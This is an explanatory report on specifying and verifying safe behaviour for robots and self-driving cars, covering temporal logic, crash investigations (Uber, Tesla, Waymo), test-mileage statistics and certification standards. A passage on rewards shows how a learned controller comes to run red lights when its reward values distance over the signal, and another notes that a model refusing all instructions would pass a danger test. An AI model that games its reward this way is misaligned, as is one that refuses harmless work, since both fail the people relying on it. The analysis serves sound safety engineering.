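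A robot can also check its assumptions while it operates. Bahnam and colleagues did this to handle the faulty accelerometer. The drone compared each reading with the acceleration that its equations of motion predicted. If the two differed too much, it used the prediction and gave more weight to the camera. The winning controller then completed all three of its remaining flights. The check required a hand-written model of the drone, even though the controller was a neural network. The check would fail if the model and the camera were wrong at the same time.

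Checks of this kind have to detect a problem early enough for the robot to respond. A car braking on a wet road can detect within a fraction of a second that it is slowing at 3 m/s² instead of 5. But if it starts braking at 20 m/s, 45 m from an obstacle, it needs 66.7 m to stop and will hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s, however quickly it detects the wet road. To prevent this, it would have to test its grip while the gap was still large, or slow down whenever a sensor detected rain. Test braking wears the brakes and disturbs the passengers, and a rain sensor will sometimes slow the car on a road with good grip.

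## Whether safe behaviour can be specified for an open-ended robot

A proof needs a specification as well as a model. For a single known obstacle, the specification is short. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write one for a car approaching a stop sign. If x is the car's position and m is the sign's, the car must keep

x ≤ m

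at every moment, whatever permitted decisions its controller makes. The controller may always brake, and the condition for accelerating is the one already worked out for the braking car.

Both conditions use only quantities that an instrument can measure. "Drive considerately" is harder to define that way. An engineer might start with a rule that a car joining a busy road must leave a two-second gap to the car behind it. In dense traffic, the car would never join and would hold up everyone waiting behind it. A considerate driver accepts a smaller gap if someone slows down to offer one. The formula would need a variable for "has offered a gap", but it couldn't rely on slowing down alone, because a driver who slows down may instead be about to turn or looking at a phone.

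"Tidy the kitchen safely" is hard to specify for a different reason, which is that the list of hazards has no natural end. Most of them are easy to write down once somebody has thought of them, such as leaving a knife within a child's reach, putting a plastic bowl on a hot hob, or pouring bleach and an acid cleaner into the same bucket. But a robot that obeys forty such rules can still cause an accident that none of them covers.

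A real car also has to find the stop sign in camera images, and nobody can define "stop sign" exactly in terms of pixels. So even x ≤ m depends on a concept the formula doesn't define.

### A specification in temporal logic

Engineers can write requirements about behaviour over time in temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to the ordinary ∧ ("and"), ¬ ("not") and ⇒ ("implies"). Manganaris and colleagues give an example for a robot in a building with two offices, a conference room and a break room. With brackets added for clarity, it is

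□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B

O₁, O₂, C and B are true when the robot is in the first office, the second office, the conference room and the break room, respectively. C_busy is true when people are using the conference room. In words, the robot must keep returning to both offices forever, stay out of the conference room while people are using it, and visit the break room at least once.

Small changes to the formula can greatly change its meaning. A single visit to the first office would satisfy ◇O₁, whereas □◇O₁ requires the robot to keep returning forever. Without the brackets, the third part would usually mean that if the conference room is busy forever, the robot isn't in it at the start. The robot could then interrupt any meeting that eventually ends.

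A program can turn such a formula into a small abstract machine that reads the robot's history step by step. The machine for the two offices has three states and returns to its starting state each time the robot has visited both. If engineers also have a finite model of the building, a model checker can either confirm that every possible run meets the specification or return a counterexample. Other programs generate a controller directly from the formula.

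Signal temporal logic extends this to measured quantities and time limits. For example, □[0,60](gap ≥ 1.5) requires a car to stay at least 1.5 m from a cyclist for the next 60 seconds. It also scores how far the car was above or below the requirement. If the smallest gap was 1.7 m, the score is 0.2 m, and if it was 1.2 m, the score is −0.3 m. Training can use this score as a reward. But these logics can only combine statements that are already defined, so they don't define what counts as considerate.

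### Safe robots that do nothing

Safety rules alone do not specify everything a robot must do. A robot that never leaves the storage room always obeys the rule about the conference room, but it fails the rest of the specification because it never visits the offices or the break room. Fulton and colleagues tested a learned controller in the video game Road Runner, where the safety rules concerned only a car and a coyote, but the controller also had to collect bird seed.

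Progress requirements matter especially for a robot meant to act without supervision. If it stops and calls a person whenever it encounters something unfamiliar, it may never break a safety rule, but the person ends up doing much of the work. Its specification must therefore define what the robot has to achieve, and perhaps how often it may ask for help.

These requirements are harder to check by observation. Seeing the robot walk into a meeting once is enough to show that it broke the rule, but no finite observation can show that it broke ◇B, because it might still visit the break room tomorrow. A time limit solves this but can make the specification impossible to satisfy. Suppose the robot must reach the break room within ten minutes and the only way there is through the conference room. If a meeting there lasts an hour, no controller can meet both requirements, and somebody has to decide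 which one takes priority.

### Missing rules, wrong rewards and missing demonstrations

When a hand-coded controller is incompletely specified, it usually lacks a rule for a situation nobody anticipated. The program then applies its other rules, and the result may make no sense in that situation.

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent error is a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour. Suppose a car gains one point per metre over a drive of fixed duration and loses 1,000 points for a collision. Running a red light saves 40 seconds, which at 15 m/s is worth 600 points. If one such run in 100 ends in a collision, the expected penalty is only 10 points, so successful training produces a car that runs red lights. Raising the penalty to 100,000 points makes the car wait at that junction. At a quieter junction, where the risk is one in 1,000, the expected penalty is 100 points and the car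 still goes. The designers wanted the car to obey the signal, but the reward depended only on distance and collisions.

A controller may not learn a safety rule even when its reward includes a penalty for breaking it. Fulton and colleagues penalised their Road Runner controller whenever it proposed an action that a safety monitor rejected. The penalty lowered the controller's overall performance and didn't make it avoid unsafe states. Yang and colleagues had better results with a penalty that grew with the size of the correction, so the form of the penalty may matter, though the tasks also differed.

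Imitation learning depends on what the demonstrations contain. Careful drivers seldom get into dangerous situations, so their recordings show little about how to get out of them. Demonstrations can also fit more than one rule. When a light turns green, the cars in the next lane usually start to move too. A network that learned to go when those cars go would match nearly all the recordings but run a red light when the next lane had a green arrow.

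### Uber's test car and a pedestrian outside a crossing

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed how the car's software had labelled her and where it had predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
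| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But each time her label changed, the prediction software discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking across the road. It then relied on a typical goal for the new label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane, while it assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road where there was no crossing, but only if it had consistently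 labelled her a pedestrian, which it never did. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

Another written rule took effect 1.2 seconds before impact. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second, the software withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. After the second passed, the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

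Estimates from the recorded speeds suggest that the failed prediction and the limit on how quickly braking could increase mattered more than the one-second delay. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m within its braking limits, so a correct prediction then would have been enough to avoid the collision. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 m away and could no longer stop in time. Without the delay, but with the same limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph because the braking would have had too little time to build up. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph.

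Other safeguards had failed or were switched off. The operator was looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, assuming perfect sensors and varying the woman's movement in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

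The prediction and braking rules were explicit design choices, and investigators could explain them line by line. But the changing labels came from perception, and the NTSB doesn't say how Uber built the perception system, so the crash isn't simply a failure of hand-coded control. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow, even when braking can't prevent a collision.

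A proof that the software followed its design would not have prevented the crash, because the design was wrong. Fulton and colleagues want perception systems to respect object permanence, meaning that objects don't vanish or start afresh from one moment to the next. This kind of requirement might have exposed the problem. Engineers could require the system to keep an object's recorded path when its label changes, without having to define what a pedestrian is.

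### A mostly learned driver

Tesla says that version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, introduced in 2024, replaced most of the hand-written code for driving on city streets with a single neural network trained on video. People no longer write a rule for each situation, so a fault is more likely to come from the training data or objective.

In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating whether FSD breaks traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, among an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction against a red light. In at least some of the reported cases, it had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa,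 Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault, and Tesla has since taken action there. Other reports describe cars that entered lanes of oncoming traffic or went straight from a turn-only lane.

These reports don't yet show that learning caused the violations. The investigation covers every version of FSD, including those before version 12, and some of the reports are unconfirmed complaints. FSD requires an attentive driver, so the regulator is asking whether drivers had enough warning to intervene.

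The reports also don't identify which part of the system failed. A car may run a red light because it misread the signal, because it read the signal correctly but chose the wrong action, or because its map was wrong. To separate these causes, NHTSA asks Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) what the system perceived in each crash, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. By 3 December 2025, the date of the request, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under its reporting order and four media reports.

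The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, an early stage that can lead to a recall, and CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* described it as still active around March 2026. That headline refers to a separate investigation into how FSD handles poor visibility, which NHTSA has upgraded to an engineering analysis. In October 2026, NHTSA also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

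### Waymo and the school bus

Waymo's robotaxis combine engineering with learning. In many US states, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces this to a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and a later software release that changed how the car predicted what other road users would do. The feature had caused no such trouble before that release. Afterwards, the software sometimes wrongly classified the stopped car as being in the bus's way, and the feature made it move. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

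Both requirements were reasonable, since a robotaxi should stay stopped for children and shouldn't obstruct a bus. The fault was in their order of priority, and Waymo's November 2025 update put staying stopped first. The report doesn't say whether people wrote the new prediction method or a computer learned it. Either way, checking the changed component alone could have missed the fault, which appeared only when that component was combined with an unchanged feature.

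The update did not end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The preliminary findings suggest that this violation resulted from the assistant's wrong answer, not from the conflict that led to the recall.

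In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. The inquiry is also meant to determine what caused the incidents, so it is too early to attribute them all to one component.

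### Instructions in plain language

General-purpose language models can also control robots, which lets people give the task in an ordinary sentence. They have an advantage in open-ended work because they have trained on descriptions of far more kitchen accidents than an engineer could list. A robot controlled by such a model may avoid mixing bleach with acid cleaner even though nobody wrote that rule for it.

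An instruction such as "tidy the kitchen safely" doesn't define a set of unsafe states. If the robot leaves a glass near the edge of a table, two people may disagree about whether it followed the instruction, and so about whether this is a counterexample. A verifier can't settle that disagreement, however well it can bound the network's outputs.

Developers who test whether a model refuses dangerous instructions also have to test whether it carries out harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test. The wording of an instruction often isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerous. "Put the pan on the stove and turn it on" is harmless unless somebody has left a towel on the stove. A model could recognise every dangerous sentence on a list and still start a fire because it overlooked the towel.

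The Austin incident shows how much can depend on a short answer in plain language. A language model might answer such questions more accurately than the assistant, but one wrong "No" from it would have had the same result. A separate rule could have kept the car stopped while its own sensors detected an extended stop arm, but those sensors would have had to detect it reliably.

Alternatively, the language model can translate the instruction into temporal logic before the robot moves. A person can then check the formula, and a verifier can check the controller against it. If someone asks the office robot to visit both offices regularly and the model writes ◇O₁ ∧ ◇O₂, a reader who knows the notation can see that a single visit to each office would satisfy the formula. This approach helps with instructions whose terms people can already define.

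### Writing down the rules of the road

Traffic law is a promising place to start because legislators have already turned some expectations about good driving into rules. The school-bus rule can be written with the operator U, "until":

□(stopped for bus ⇒ (standing still U signals off))

Even a short rule can be hard to specify correctly, such as the rule that a car stopped for a school bus with its signals on must stand still until the signals go off. Manganaris and colleagues define "until" so that the formula holds only if the signals eventually go off. If a bus breaks down with its lights flashing forever, a car that waits behind it forever still violates the formula. A weaker definition of "until" avoids this, but somebody must also decide what the car should do if the bus driver waves it past.

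Formal rules make conflicts easier to find. If engineers had also written Waymo's requirement not to block a bus as a formula, a program could have searched for situations in which the car can't satisfy both rules. Lawmakers or engineers could then have decided which rule takes priority before a car encountered one on the road. But a formula can't correct wrong information. In Austin, the answer "No" wrongly indicated that the signals were off, so a car that followed the formula perfectly would also have driven on.

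### Restricting where the robot works

Developers can also shorten the list of situations a specification must cover by limiting the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and conditions a vehicle is designed for. This makes some specifications manageable. A warehouse robot on a fenced floor doesn't need rules about school buses, and a kitchen robot that may handle only plastic dishes doesn't need rules about knives.

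Uber had restricted its car to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. The software enforced the map boundaries, but the operator had to judge the weather. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. The restrictions still allowed the car to drive where people could walk across the road, a situation the design failed to cover. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day on a stretch of about 150 m around the crash site.

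Sometimes it is easier to change the surroundings than the specification. At the time of the crash, a decorative brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath leading to the road. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. This made people less likely to cross there, but they could do so, and a guarantee would still have to cover pedestrians.

### Learning the specification from people

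If people can't write down what considerate driving is, a computer might infer it from how they drive. In the simplest case, engineers write a rule with a number missing, such as "keep at least c metres from a cyclist", and choose c from recordings of human drivers. If c is the smallest gap recorded, the most careless driver sets the standard, but if c is the average, a large share of ordinary drivers would break the rule. People still have to decide which drivers the car should resemble.

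Four cars had already passed the school bus in Austin when the Waymo car drove on, and another followed. A program that inferred the rule from those drivers would have learned that passing a stopped school bus is normal. Asking people which of two recorded drives they prefer could help, because many drivers who break a rule still want others to follow it. But a rule learned from their answers would be an estimate, and it could be wrong in situations that nobody had judged.

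A learned specification is more useful if people can read it before the robot relies on it. They might notice that a learned formula permits passing a school bus and correct it. A verifier could then check either a hand-coded or a learned controller against the corrected formula. If the specification is instead a neural network that scores behaviour, a proof can at most show that the controller scores well, not that a high score means the behaviour is safe.

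## What evidence is enough: test records and certification rules

Nobody can prove that a car drives considerately without a precise definition of considerate driving, but developers can show how the car has behaved so far. That record reflects the whole car, including the physical brakes and cameras, which a proof can only make assumptions about. Anyone can count the crashes in it without knowing how the software was made. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare the failures are.

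### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of getting through n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that fails once in 100 attempts would complete 300 in a row about 5% of the time. After 300 clean attempts, an analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any n, the bound is the value of p that satisfies

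(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

For the racing drone's 15 clean laps this gives 20%, slightly above the exact figure of 18%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the US research organisation RAND, applied this kind of reasoning to road deaths, using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse would take 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles without a death. That comes to 275 million miles, the figure *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years.

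If one death occurs during testing, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car's death rate is 20% lower than the human rate takes about five billion miles. Over that distance, we would expect 55 deaths at the human rate and 44 at the safer car's rate. Over shorter distances, the difference is hard to distinguish from chance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale.

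Injuries are far more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles of testing to establish an injury rate. The US rate in 2015 was 78 injuries per 100 million miles, according to RAND testimony, and about four million miles without an injury would be enough to demonstrate a rate that low.

Regulators want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this from flight records alone is impractical, because it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 82 years for 10,000 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day.

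### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
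| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury figure works out to three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true rate could be about three times as high, but that would still be a reduction of 85%.

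Waymo's mileage almost exactly matches the distance Kalra and Paddock called for in their RAND calculation, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. Their figure assumes that nobody dies, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. At the death rate in the RAND calculation, about three deaths would be expected over that distance.

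An independent study reached a smaller but still large figure. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies report scrapes that most drivers would not report to the police, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and counted only those crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer that caused injuries.

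The results varied by city: crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that differences in which crashes count as reportable may explain some of the variation. In Waymo's own data, injury crashes fell more in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), the opposite pattern. Any single percentage for "safety" therefore depends heavily on which crashes are included.

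Critics also question the comparison group. Streetsblog USA's headline calls the human standard "way too low", since the average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies with insurance data from 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than even recent models driven by people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the cars in the IIHS study didn't use freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, and that they often run empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the airbag figure fell just as much.

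This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, but it doesn't show that they obey any particular rule. The cars that drove past stopped school buses hit nobody, so the injury figures don't include those failures. The record also doesn't show whether hand-coded or learned control made the cars safer, because Waymo's software combines engineered and learned parts. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, and doesn't treat the injury figures as proof. A safety case is a structured argument that links claims about the system to tests and other evidence.

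Outsiders can't do the calculation for other companies because US rules require them to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo was the only company in the IIHS study with published mileage.

### A 96% success rate in a factory

In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reports that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That figure measures how often the robot completed its task, not how often it worked safely. A run might count as a success even if the robot's arm swung past a worker's head, or as a failure because a part landed in the wrong tray, which harms nobody.

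A safety rate counts dangerous events per hour or per attempt. If the robot makes 60 attempts an hour and succeeds at 96% of them, it fails 2.4 times an hour. A common target for industrial safety functions is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To meet it, fewer than one in 2.4 million of the robot's failures could be dangerous. The success rate doesn't measure that share, and it is also an uncertain measure of performance. If the robot succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 9%.

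Any safety record from such a robot would also go out of date quickly. When Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the previous version in July, it acknowledged that its robots still had to get faster. An arm moving twice as fast carries four times the kinetic energy, so months of harmless bumps at low speed would be weak evidence that the faster robot is safe.

### When old evidence stops counting

The rule of three assumes that every attempt has the same chance of failure. New conditions break that assumption even if the software stays the same. For example, none of Waymo's current cities gets much snow. If a fleet moved to a city where 5% of its miles were in snow, and it crashed 20 times as often on those miles, its overall crash rate would almost double.

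A software update also breaks the assumption. Suppose a fleet completes 275 million miles without a death, and then an update makes it ten times as deadly as human drivers. The new version would have a 90% chance of driving its first million miles without killing anyone, so those miles would give almost no warning. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too little data for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's past safety, but the latest release has driven only some of those miles.

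Engineers can count miles driven by an old version as evidence for a new one only if they have reason to believe that the update made nothing worse. This is usually easier to show for an edit to hand-written code than for a retrained network, though the school-bus recall shows that even a change to one component can cause problems elsewhere. A verifier may need only minutes to recheck a network against a proved control envelope, but a road record takes years to rebuild, whether the update was hand-coded or learned.

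### Tracing and coverage in aircraft software

Because no airline could fly three billion test hours, aviation authorities judge software largely by how engineers developed and checked it. The main standard is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. It assigns software a level based on the harm a failure could do, from A, where the aircraft could be lost, to E, where safety isn't affected. Levels closer to A require more evidence.

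Much of that evidence consists of traces between requirements and code. Engineers break each requirement into more detailed ones and link each of those to the code that implements it.

Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the tests run. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can affect the result by itself. Suppose a car may accelerate only if the gap is large enough and the road is dry. Three tests are enough at Level A: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. If the tests for all the requirements leave some code unexecuted, either a test is missing or the code does something that isn't in the requirements.

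Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why requirements tracing and structural coverage don't suit neural networks. An individual weight has no requirement to trace to, and a single test can achieve 100% coverage because every input passes through all the neurons.

Tests can exercise all of a network's code and still miss a fault. The faulty two-neuron network for the braking car accelerates when it shouldn't at gaps between 50 and 54.35 m. One test at 60 m runs every operation in the network, and the network responds safely. If a programmer writes each relu as an if-statement, adding a second test at 35 m is enough to make both decisions come out both ways. The network passes that test too, because both tests fall outside the faulty range.

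Coverage can miss the same fault in hand-written code. If a programmer typed 50 instead of 54.35 in the braking rule, tests at 35 and 60 m would cover both branches and pass. A reviewer who traced the number back to its requirement would probably find the mistake, but no reviewer could trace a weight that way. Treating the weights as data under DO-178C's separate rules for tables of values doesn't help either, because those rules require engineers to check that each element has the correct value, and a single weight has no correct value to compare it with.

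These techniques can't replace a proof about the closed loop. Tracing wouldn't have exposed the flaw in TCAS version 7.0, because the flaw was in the specified logic. A supplement called DO-333 has let applicants replace some tests with formal proofs since 2011, but DO-178C doesn't require such proofs even at Level A.

### Where the rules for learned aircraft software stand

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, in which a small neural network recommends a cruising altitude and the pilot decides whether to follow it. The company documented the network's training data, intended conditions and test results, and the FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could satisfy its existing rules. The project avoided one of the main obstacles because the function is at Level D, where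 DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage. At first, the FAA will consider only frozen systems, which it calls "learned" rather than "learning".

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general rules, proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07). Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. Reinforcement learning, which was used to train many of the robot controllers described so far, is to be covered later. According to Bailey (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write the framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

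EASA's technical guidance covers more than its proposed rules. A draft that EASA (2026) released in June adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may be far away or not involved at all. The draft is a non-binding concept paper, and comments on it closed on 12 August.

The draft replaces some of the tracing with what EASA calls learning assurance: evidence that the training data suit the task and that the model works on cases it hasn't seen. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the draft's opening chapters, adds that a precise description of the permitted operating conditions stands in for the missing links between requirements and behaviour. The summary also describes an independent system that would replace a watchful human when nobody is supervising, much like the safety monitors in the Simplex tradition.

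EASA's draft framework classes some hand-written software as AI, along with learned software. By the same account, a program counts as AI if it draws its own inferences from rules that people wrote, but not if it is a conventional program that carries out those rules step by step. The distinction therefore depends on whether people can trace the program's behaviour, which they can't do for some hand-built systems.

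In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool that helps write conventional software may not need approval if people or other programs fully and independently verify its output. A coding agent could then write a controller without being certified itself, but the controller would still need all the usual evidence.

Both authorities hope to rely on a joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, but its publication has been delayed. In August 2025 the standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming to publish it in June 2026. That June, the annual report from EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as in development, and the working group's page at EUROCAE shows a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

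The first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. EASA also says it will initially accept no machine learning at Levels A and B, and at lower levels only networks trained offline on labelled examples. Approval of the most critical aircraft software therefore currently depends on how the software was produced.

That reflects a lack of agreed evidence more than a finding that learned software is dangerous. The FAA has criticised the draft standard for concentrating on the development process, and wants measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much small changes in the input alter its output. This is closer to the view that how a controller was produced matters little, although most of these measurements are statistical and none proves how the closed loop will behave.

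### The EU Machinery Regulation

Robots in European factories come under Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers of most machines may assess their own products and declare that they comply, but an outside body must always take part in the assessment for the six categories listed in Part A of Annex I.

Two of those categories concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in. A safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person comes too close, reduces a risk that would increase if the function failed. A neural network that only decides how to grip a box isn't in either category if a conventional system stops the arm.

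The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it isn't entirely clear whether the two categories include a frozen network that performs a safety function. The more natural reading is that they exclude it, because its behaviour no longer evolves. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal covered all software that ensures safety functions, including AI systems, and lawmakers later narrowed the wording. In the risk assessment, manufacturers must also consider how a machine's behaviour is intended to evolve over its lifetime, which makes sense only for machines that change.

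However, the Regulation's preamble justifies outside assessment partly on the grounds that such systems are opaque and depend on data, and both are true of a frozen network. A manufacturer who relies on the narrower reading therefore takes some legal risk. Under either reading, the frozen network has to meet the Regulation's general safety requirements, and only the compulsory outside assessment is in doubt.

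Machines that do evolve face extra requirements. They must stay within their defined task and space, people must be able to correct them at any time, and software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. Under the Regulation, someone who modifies a machine after sale can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the manufacturer didn't plan the change and it creates a new hazard that requires new protective measures. The change can be physical or digital, including rewriting a program or retraining a network.

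### Standards for industrial robots and humanoids

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was published in a new edition in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, including robots that work close to people. The standard focuses on safety functions such as limiting speed and stopping. A learned controller may plan the robot's movements if a system of the required reliability can limit or stop them, which in practice favours designs with a separate monitor.

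Engineers usually express that reliability as a performance level from ISO 13849-1. Level d, a common choice for robots, allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. By the rule of three, demonstrating the weaker end of that range would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 125 days for 1,000 robots running continuously. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of switches, relays and processors and from how well the system detects faults. This calculation works for parts that wear out, but software faults are present from the start, so ISO 13849-1 controls them through requirements on the development process, as DO-178C does.

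The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a functional-safety standard on which many industrial standards build, advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest safety level. It gives the same advice about software that reconfigures itself while running, without mentioning learning. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards can be applied to it fully, only with additional measures, or not at all. A simple learned model can therefore be in a more favourable class than a complicated one.

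Most of these standards assume that a machine becomes safe when it stops. They fit humanoids badly because a humanoid that stops controlling its balance can fall. In 2025 ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. The balance controller in these robots is part of the safety function, so if it is a neural network, the robot's manufacturer can't keep learned control out of the safety assessment by adding an emergency stop.

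### Method, change and risk

| Rule | How control was made | Whether it can change | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Matters indirectly, through tracing and coverage | Changes need new evidence | Sets the level |
| EASA's AI guidance | Decides whether it applies | Offline training only at first | Sets the level |
| FAA approach to AI | Calls for extra evidence | Fixed models only at first | Low-risk uses first |
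| EU Machinery Regulation, Part A | Matters only if behaviour also evolves | Decisive | Safety functions only |
| ISO 10218 with ISO 13849-1 | No general distinction | Changes need reassessment | Sets the required reliability |
| US crash reporting | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Depends on the crash |

Only the aviation rules for AI depend directly on how engineers made the controller. The Machinery Regulation's special categories depend on whether a learned safety function can change. Robot standards and US crash reporting depend mainly on what could go wrong or already has. None of these rules treats code as safe just because a person wrote it. But engineers and regulators have had agreed methods for checking hand-written code for decades, and they have not yet agreed on any for learned control at the highest aircraft levels.
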